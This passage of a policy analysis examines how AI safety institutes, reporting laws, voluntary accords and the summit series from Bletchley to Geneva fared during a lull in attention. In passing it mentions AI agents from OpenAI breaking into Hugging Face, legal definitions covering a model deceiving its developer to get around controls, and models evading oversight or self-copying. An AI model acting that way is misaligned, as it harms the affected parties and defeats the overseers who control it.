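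The word "safety" has also remained more common in the names of institutes outside the United States and the United Kingdom. The Canadian, Japanese, Korean and Singaporean institutes all originally had it in their English names, and Australia chose it for an institute it announced in November 2025, during the lull. The UK institute signed a partnership with the Australian one in May 2026. The French name uses *sécurité*, which can mean either safety or security.

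### A label or a conversion

Conversion requires a different purpose, so dropping one subject from a long list is not enough. A renamed body has been converted if, a year or so later, a main founding purpose has disappeared from its work or officials have added a purpose that can override it. If neither has happened, only the label has changed, though the remit may also be narrower. A halt to publication does not by itself count as conversion, because the staff may still be doing the same work in private, which is a case of hollowing out.

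| Body and change | Founding purpose afterwards | New purpose that could override it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, 2025 | Continued; more published on loss of control | None evident | New label, narrower remit |
| US centre, 2025 | Testing continued | Promoting American AI and resisting foreign rules | Partial conversion |
| US centre, 2026 | Same tasks | None in the new text | New label |
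| NIST consortium, 2026 | Earlier work unknown | Encouraging innovation | Possible conversion |
| International network, 2025 | Joint work on testing continued | None evident | New label, narrower remit |
| Institutes of Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, India and France; EU AI Office | No comparable renaming known | None known | No conversion shown |

The verdict on the US centre is the most debatable. MacKenzie saw its core mission continuing under a new name, and the testing supports that view. But the centre must now both look for dangers in American models and help to sell them abroad, and a damaging report on a model would make it harder to sell. Reports on American models stopped while those on Chinese models continued, as one would expect if promotion were taking priority. However, the national security reasons that officials give for secrecy would produce the same pattern.

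The two countries also differ in whether their institutions needed these changes to survive. In Britain the government already supported the institute, and there is no sign that it would have closed without a new name. In the United States the centre was in real danger in early 2025. But the name the administration nearly chose for it that May, the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, still contained the disputed word "safety", so the new tasks probably did more to protect the centre than the new name.

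## Duties to report to governments

A reporting duty needs hardly any money and has no director to dismiss. Officials can decline to enforce it, but ending it means cancelling the rule itself, and who can do that depends on the rule's legal form.

| Duty or promise | Legal form | Who can end it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US duty to report large training runs | Presidential order under an older statute | The president | Revoked in January 2025 |
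| EU duties on general-purpose models | EU regulation | European Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | In force, with an enforcer since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | State legislature and governor; Congress; courts | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | State statute | The same | Audits begin in 2028 |
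| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Voluntary | Each company, for itself | Open since February 2025 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Each company, for itself | Signed in September 2026 |

The only duty in the table that has ended is the one that a single person could cancel. The two voluntary arrangements have even less legal force, but both still exist, probably because participants have to do so little under them that nobody has bothered to oppose them.

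### The American order and its unfinished rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing the most powerful AI models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand reports from companies to assess whether American industry can support the country's defence. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

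Commerce began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule to make the reports regular, which it published in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would tell the department about any training run above the threshold that it planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. They had to cover:

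- the company's training plans, and how it protected the work from intruders;
- who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people search a model for flaws and dangerous abilities, and what the company had done about them.

Public comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in November. Commerce appears never to have issued a final version. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked the executive order that the proposed rule had cited as part of its authority.

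Even if the department had finished the rule sooner, it might not have survived. Agencies normally need a new rule-making to repeal a finished rule, which takes months or years. But the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress cancel rules from the last months of the old one by simple majorities, and Republicans had just won both chambers. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports.

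Companies had little reason to fight the duty, but it also had few potential defenders. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs. The answers were confidential, so no customer, insurer or outside researcher would have missed them.

### Europe's duties on general-purpose models

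The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Every provider must document its model for the authorities and for businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure.

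These duties have applied since August 2025. A Code of Practice, published the month before, explains how to meet them in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is optional, but a company that does not sign must show that it complies in some other way. (The code that more than 180 organisations had signed by August 2026 is a different one, on labelling AI-generated content.)

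For the first year, nobody could punish a company for ignoring the duties. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

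The office sent its first requests for information the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August.

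In some of the requests, the Commission asked developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside testers, and how they monitor a model after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that she had not written to every developer because the Commission was already in close contact with some. Other requests, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Many developers had published little or nothing about their data a year after the law required it.

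The incidents of the summer probably influenced the questions. But legislators had set the starting date of the Commission's powers in 2024, before anyone knew whether AI safety would be in the news in August 2026. A decision written into law with a timetable can last through a lull in political attention until attention returns. The duty to report incidents also seems to have worked at least once, since Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act.

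The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants. It moved the main deadline back 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI inside regulated products back a year, to 2 August 2028. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models or the date when their enforcement starts, though legislators could have moved that date too.

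The difference has at least two plausible explanations. First, the high-risk rules affect many European businesses, and the technical standards those businesses needed were late. The duties on general-purpose models affect a small number of companies, most of them American, with less support in European parliaments. Second, those duties already applied when the Commission proposed the delay, so the companies had done much of the preparation. The second explanation would be an example of policy feedback, but the first explains the outcome just as well.

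The Act also lets some outsiders help enforce it. Businesses that build products on someone else's model have a legal right to complain to the AI Office if the provider breaks the rules, as Mondaq notes. They have a commercial reason to do so because they need accurate documentation for their own work. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 independent experts assists it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

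So far the Commission has only asked questions, which comes before any formal investigation. It has not yet shown that it would fine a large American developer over the objections of an American president.

### Three American states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert an authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up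 to $1 million for each violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either law by requiring annual audits, starting in 2028.

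California and New York enacted their laws in the second half of 2025, when the federal government had lost interest in AI safety, so renewed alarm can't explain them. A better explanation is that public worry never fell and legislators had been working on earlier versions of both bills since before the lull.

The laws also preserved part of Biden's order, even though the reporting duty itself was cancelled. California and New York adopted the order's figure of 10^26 operations, and the main federal bill took it from them. The scorecard for persistence doesn't count this because it tracks institutions, not the ideas that other legislators copy from them.

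State legislatures can weaken their own AI laws. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, delayed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a weaker one based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed important testing requirements. xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the old law, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but Colorado's governor had doubts about the law from the day he signed it.

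### Federal attempts to override them

Congress can override, or preempt, state law by passing a statute. The Trump administration and its allies have sought such a statute since 2025 and have also looked for alternatives.

| Date | Attempt | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | A ban in the annual defence bill | Failed |
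| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, which threatens states with lawsuits and loss of broadband money | A task force exists; no court has ruled for its theory |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress to act | No statute |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | In committee, with a rewrite under way |

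Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) covers the first two failures. The executive order told several agencies to help, but National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the communications regulator had all fallen behind by May 2026. The White House said in its framework that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026), but the framework has no legal force.

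The most serious attempt is the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the 269-page draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. The dispute over the draft's treatment of state laws also held back money for the US centre. For three years, the draft would have stopped states from regulating how developers build models, but not how people use them. In return, it would have imposed federal duties on the largest developers. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) lists published safety plans, independent audits every six months, and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

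Those federal duties and the ban on state laws would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Stricter but temporary federal duties would have replaced permanent state ones. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah who wants a reporting law there, objected to the length of the ban. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said at a debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

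The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the three state laws. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

The Democratic victories in November changed the bill's direction. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preserve state laws stricter than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. If that version became law, it would add a federal duty without cancelling the stricter state ones. But it would need the president's signature, which seems unlikely given his framework.

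State reporting duties have a kind of defender that the federal institutes lack, because many state officials will fight to keep their power to legislate, whatever they think of AI. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue over the administration's order, and the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to a separate federal move, according to Broadband Breakfast. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that the union federation AFL-CIO also opposed preemption in June because it wants states to be able to protect workers. Neither group has much of a stake in the form that a developer sends to California's emergency office, but their opposition to preemption helps protect the duty to send it.

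Delay also helps the states. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, told a meeting in May that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption", because states keep passing more laws that differ from one another (Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026)).

### Two voluntary arrangements

The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct has had a reporting framework since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their models and govern themselves. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers without auditing them. Twenty organisations filed in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several large Japanese companies.

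The framework began in the same month as the Paris summit, so companies took part when political interest in safety was falling. But companies are supposed to update their reports every year, and the first one brings most of the good publicity. It is unclear how many of the twenty have filed again. If a company stops, the OECD cannot make it file another report.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it is a voluntary promise to police themselves. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These terms may produce more reports for directors than for officials. The accord was signed at the height of the alarm, so it has not been through a lull in political attention. Like the promises companies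 made at Seoul, it has no penalty for leaving.

Both arrangements could still matter if a legislature later turns them into law. Companies that already employ an outside auditor would find it hard to argue that audits are impossible.

### Whether compliance wins supporters

There is some evidence that companies come to prefer a familiar duty once they have paid to comply with it. Large technology companies increasingly lobby for a single federal standard. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, says both the large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and outside audits. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said companies wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake".

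But the federal duty these companies are defending does not exist yet, and they oppose the state laws that made them want it. Their support may also have little to do with money already spent on compliance. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before California's legislature passed it, when no developer had spent anything on complying with it.

Auditors have a clearer interest, since a law that requires audits guarantees them customers. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron, similarly made public companies pay auditors to check their financial controls. Congress later exempted many smaller companies, but the duty on large ones has lasted more than twenty years. AI auditors are still a small group, and Illinois will not require their services until 2028, so they are not yet much of a constituency.

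Auditors whom developers choose and pay have good reason to want audits to continue, but less reason to make them strict. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal body accredit auditors, assign them to companies and fund the system through industry fees. Auditors would then still have an interest in keeping the duty, but would depend less on any one developer.

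Lawyers and consultants already earn money from the AI Act. Mätzler, for example, is a partner in a firm that serves as the European representative for model providers, which the Act requires companies based elsewhere to have. But such firms have so far been too few to matter much politically, and there is little evidence that developers themselves have hired large compliance teams.

Compliance costs do not explain the opposition very well. At $200 an hour, the reports under Biden's order would have cost the whole industry about $1 million a year. CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws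 in general, so it is almost no help in judging what a safety report costs.

Companies seem to worry more about what a report will reveal and which rules might come next. The weak response to the EU's training-data rule fits this. The required summary is easy to fill in, but it may show authors and musicians that a developer has used their work, and they can sue. In 2025, a US judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement in one such case. The training-data rule therefore has organised defenders with money at stake, while the safety duties have no comparable group.

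Some opponents also organised before they had any compliance costs. In November 2025, before the RAISE Act was signed, Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. His opponents were reacting to the prospect of regulation, not to the experience of complying with it, and perhaps hoped to discourage legislators elsewhere.

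### Fixed thresholds and drift

A threshold of 10^26 operations will cover a different set of models each year. As computing gets cheaper, more developers will cross it, including some whose models are no longer unusual. The threshold also drifts as methods improve. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then a model that once took *C* operations will take

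*C* / *g*^*t*

after *t* years. Estimates of *g* vary widely. With *g* = 3, an ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in late 2026, which is below both the American and the European thresholds.

The computation used to train new models does not rise steadily at individual companies either. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less computation to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is more capable. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can also be quite capable while needing little computation to train.

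Newer laws deal with some of this. The June federal draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, as California's law does, and developers now do much of their training in those later stages. However, the full duties under both also depend on revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a dangerous but cheaply trained model would escape most of them.

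The power to correct a threshold also depends on its legal form. Biden's order required the commerce secretary to update the figure, but that requirement ended with the order. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, and can also apply the heavier duties to a model that falls below it. In California, a state department will recommend changes from 2027, but only the legislature can make them, and few of its members may be interested at the time.

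Threshold drift is still mostly a future problem, since the laws are written around the largest developers, which remain the main concern. The definition of an incident may already be out of date. California's law counts a loss of control over a model if it causes death or injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether it met the second test. The June federal draft would have counted any loss of control of a frontier model, and Trahan's rewrite would reportedly widen incident reporting further.

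## The summit series from Bletchley to Geneva

A government can volunteer to host the next AI summit. If the current host agrees, that government pays for the meeting, chooses its name and theme, and leads the drafting of the closing text. By the end of the meeting, another government has usually volunteered to host the following one. No treaty sets out this process, and the series has no permanent secretariat.

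Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, attended the Bletchley Park summit and said in Paris in February 2025 that his country would like to host one. That June the government announced that it intended to do so. It wanted to help shape the debate on AI and strengthen Switzerland's position as a centre of research, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). The Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government confirmed it had the money but left the final decision to the next summit in New Delhi. President Guy Parmelin announced there in February that Switzerland would host the 2027 summit. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

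Hosting brings prestige, so governments have a reason to volunteer, and the summits continue as long as one does. That becomes more likely as more governments take part. Suppose each government has a 5 per cent chance of offering in a given year, independently of the rest. With the 28 countries that attended Bletchley, the series would lack a host in 0.95^28, or about 24 per cent, of years. With 90 countries the figure is about 1 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, and offers are not really independent, since a loss of prestige would affect every possible host at once, but having more potential volunteers clearly helps the series continue.

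The summit series also benefits from vagueness, because hosts can use the meetings for their own purposes. At Bletchley, governments promised to work together through "future international AI Safety Summits", but none of the four later summits has "safety" in its title.

### Four summits and their closing texts

One way to track the change is to measure how much of each closing text deals with severe risks. The measure used here is the number of words in sentences that contain "frontier", "severe" or "catastrophic", divided by the number of words in the whole text, excluding its list of signatories. "Frontier" is the usual term for the most advanced models.

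| Summit | Stated priorities | Signatories | Notable absentees | Share on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control of the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | 38% |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU; ministers: 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, from both texts | Leaders 3%; ministers 34% |
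| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | About 60 | United States and Britain | 0% |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven themes, including skills, access, science, energy and economic growth | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Nigeria and Türkiye | 0% |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, is 1,135 words long. It refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns. It also discusses development goals, human rights and the digital divide at some length, so the agenda covered more than extreme risk from the start.

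*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, reproduces the two main texts from Seoul. The leaders hardly mentioned severe risks. A day later, their ministers were more specific than anyone at Bletchley had been, describing models that could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight or copy themselves without permission. If the search covers only "severe" and "catastrophic", and not "frontier", Bletchley's share falls to 2 per cent and the Seoul ministers' to 18 per cent, so by this stricter count attention to the worst risks peaked at the second summit.

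The ministers also planned to define thresholds for severe risk from a model, and hoped to have proposals ready for the Paris summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported the plan under the heading "AI Risk Thresholds to Be Decided in France". The governments that signed the Paris statement did not agree on any thresholds. The French hosts had wider interests and were not obliged to complete the work the Koreans and the British had started.

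The American and British governments both refused to sign the statement in Paris. *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* (Thian, 2025) cites national security, the burden of regulation and national control over AI policy as the reasons. The two governments' objections differed. Vice President Vance complained in Paris of too much regulation, while a British spokesperson said that the statement did not adequately address the harder questions about national security. Britain therefore found the text too thin on a subject close to the summits' original one.

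A year later both governments signed the declaration in New Delhi, which had even less substance. The version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its section on secure and trusted AI recommends voluntary, industry-led measures and says it remains important to better understand "potential security aspects". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments. American and Chinese support became public late on the Saturday, a day after most people had expected the declaration.

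Press counts of the signatories differ. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports 86 countries and two organisations, while Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports 89 countries and the EU. The ministry lists 90 countries, so some governments probably signed after the first reports. About 118 countries took part, according to Millennium Post's *AI for All*, so more than two dozen attended without endorsing even this declaration.

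The word count is crude. It includes a Bletchley sentence about research networks but misses another about losing control of models. An annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration is entirely about safety research but scores zero because it contains none of the three words. The Paris statement also scores zero, although its signatories praised the work on safety at the first two summits. Differences of a few points are therefore meaningless, but word choice alone can't explain a fall from more than a third to zero.

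The drop coincides with the lull in official attention, which began at Paris and had not ended by New Delhi. So the texts can't show whether the hosts changed the subject or whether any host would have written much the same that year.

### Plans for Geneva and the Emirates

The Geneva summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, will be the first since the alarm about AI returned. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), dated 12 August, lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The second priority brings back the idea of safety, at least in the wording.

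The Swiss government changed its emphasis before settling on this formula. In February, Parmelin said Geneva would concentrate on international law and commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. In June, officials were still stressing law and fundamental rights, and told ThePrint they had chosen the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" because it suited Swiss neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). Rösti then presented the two current priorities in a speech to AI for Good, a yearly UN event on practical uses of AI (NDTV, 2026).

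He gave that speech in early July, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The government confirmed its plans in August with the same priorities. Either the incident did not worry the organisers enough to rewrite the theme, or they thought the theme was broad enough to cover it. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lends some support to the second reading, as it describes the framework as "sufficiently open" to take in new developments. The host could put runaway agents at the top of the agenda or leave them out without changing the published plan.

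Outside groups also had views on what the summit should achieve. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026) summarises a roundtable and written submissions. Contributors wanted practical governance, infrastructure that others can audit, and tools that remain useful after the summit. They thought Switzerland's advantage was its trustworthiness as a host, not its size.

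The budget is modest. In 2025 the Swiss government expected the summit to cost it nothing beyond existing funds and sponsorship. By August 2026 it put the main event at about CHF 6 million, with companies expected to pay part. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports that sponsors are barred from exerting undue influence on the event. To save money, Switzerland also won't hold a meeting of heads of state and government, according to Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf*. This is a loss because the AI summits, like the Nuclear Security Summits, rely on leaders' attendance to produce promises. A communications minister can also make promises, but can rarely commit a defence ministry or a treasury.

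By the end of 2026, little was public about the 2028 summit beyond the year and the host, the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates signed at Bletchley, in Seoul and in New Delhi. They are investing heavily in AI and data centres, and have good commercial reasons to hold a summit about investment.

### Two products that outlived their summits

The first two summits produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises by companies, and the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review with a staff.

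At Bletchley, four large developers promised to give the UK institute early access to their models. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). A month later, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments at Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it measured the risks of its models. In the strongest promise, mentioned in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, the companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not mitigate.

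More organisations had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Several companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published their frameworks in the last days before the Paris summit, so the date worked as a deadline even though the French hosts had other priorities. In late 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had signed the commitments, so 60 per cent of the signatories had a published framework. Some of the other eight may have published one since, or may have had documents that METR did not count as frameworks.

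At least two of the 12 later loosened their frameworks, though an exact total would be hard to defend because companies often tighten one clause and loosen another in the same revision. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Both changes came during the lull, when governments were unlikely to object, and the commitments gave them no right to do so.

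What remains of the Seoul commitments is now partly backed by law, because California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act impose much of the same requirements. If OpenAI or Anthropic withdrew from the commitments, it would still have to produce most of its safety framework. The companies with no framework in METR's count are mostly smaller or based in Asia, and these laws apply less readily to them.

The International AI Safety Report has done better. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, it began as the "State of the Science" report, which the British government commissioned from the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio at Bletchley. An interim edition came out in May 2024 for the Seoul summit, and the first full edition in January 2025 for Paris. Two short updates followed in autumn 2025, partly because the field was moving too quickly for a yearly report. The second full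 edition came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations support the report and name experts to a panel that advises its writers. Britain funds it, and the UK institute provides the secretariat. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, according to Time. The report still came out, with more than a hundred contributors, so its publication did not depend on support from the country where most of the leading developers are based.

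The report depends a great deal on Britain. Gray found that the international organisations still doing real work had capable staff and independence. The report has capable staff but lacks that independence, because the UK institute answers to British ministers. A few other governments could make the report much more secure by sharing its cost, which is small compared with national AI budgets.

The International AI Safety Report's link with the summits has also weakened. The Seoul ministers welcomed the interim edition by name and looked forward to the final one. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the report, though the second edition had just come out. The summits still provide a publication date and an audience of officials, but a scientific review can have both without a summit.

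### The United Nations as successor or rival

The UN General Assembly created two bodies of its own in August 2025. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual summary of the evidence. Both cover only non-military uses of AI. The assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

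The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Rösti spoke there too, and called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process with people at its centre (Swissinfo, *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*, 2026). The second is due in New York in 2027, the same year as the Geneva summit.

Unlike the summits, the UN bodies have a founding resolution, officials to organise them, and members who do not need an invitation. They also do not depend on a country volunteering to host each year. If the summit series ran out of hosts, the UN dialogue could take over most of the New Delhi agenda the following summer, with little difference for most delegates.

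The UN process would be a poor successor to Bletchley. The United States, which has the most influence over frontier developers, voted against the panel, and a meeting of more than 190 states is an awkward place to discuss test results for an unreleased model. The mandate also excludes military matters, which include some cyberattacks by AI agents. The smaller network of institutes is better suited to the technical work, although its members do not set policy.

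The panel is a closer rival to the International AI Safety Report. Both review the same research and need senior scientists with time for the work. Governments that contribute to one may see little reason to pay for the other. The panel has wider political standing, while the report started more than two years earlier and concentrates on general-purpose models and their risks. A sensible division would leave the technical review to the report and let the panel draw on it for broader questions, but nothing requires this.

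Switzerland may be trying to bring the two tracks together. Its summit will run back-to-back with AI for Good, which the UN's telecommunications agency runs, and Rösti says he wants stable processes for international dialogue. A lasting secretariat in Geneva would be the most useful thing the summit could produce, but later hosts might not want one because it would limit their freedom.

### Diverted from safety, or opened to more countries

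One of the two main views of the series is that later hosts turned a forum for preventing disasters into a trade fair. The other is that a narrow meeting of mostly rich countries became one that the rest of the world had a reason to attend. Optimism about the second view, in the style of *The Batch*, was common after New Delhi. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed a shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, about five months before the hazards became real.

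Of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration, 64 had not been at Bletchley. Many of these newcomers have no frontier developers and are more worried about being shut out of AI than about losing control of it. Parmelin urged smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not decide everything. Smaller nations have a fair claim to be heard, since the harm from a model that escapes its developer's control or helps to start an epidemic would not stop at the borders of the countries that built it.

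But these figures can't show that the 64 would have refused to attend a safety summit, because Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting and the British had not invited them. Those who did come included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, and all of them signed a text with more than a third of its words on frontier risks. The best evidence for the second view is that China and Brazil did not sign the more specific ministers' statement at Seoul, but this evidence is weak because governments have many reasons for not signing a statement.

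Whether governments sign seems to depend more on how little a text requires of them than on its subject. Paris and New Delhi both had broad agendas, but the United States rejected the Paris text and accepted the New Delhi text, which praised voluntary measures and national sovereignty. Agreement among 90 governments means less than it appears to if they will sign only what requires nothing of them.

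The agenda could widen without losing its safety content. The Seoul ministers gave equal weight to safety, innovation and inclusivity, and still devoted about a third of their statement to frontier and severe risks. Company commitments changed in the same way as the summit texts. At Seoul, companies promised to measure and limit dangers, but according to Global Government Forum, their commitments at New Delhi concerned evidence about how people use AI and how it affects jobs. Such evidence is useful, but it does not replace the thresholds that ministers had planned to agree on in Paris.

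The summit series meets the test for conversion applied earlier to the renamed institutes, because its main founding purpose has disappeared from the closing texts. It survived the lull, and even grew, largely because it became an event that officials with no interest in safety were happy to host.

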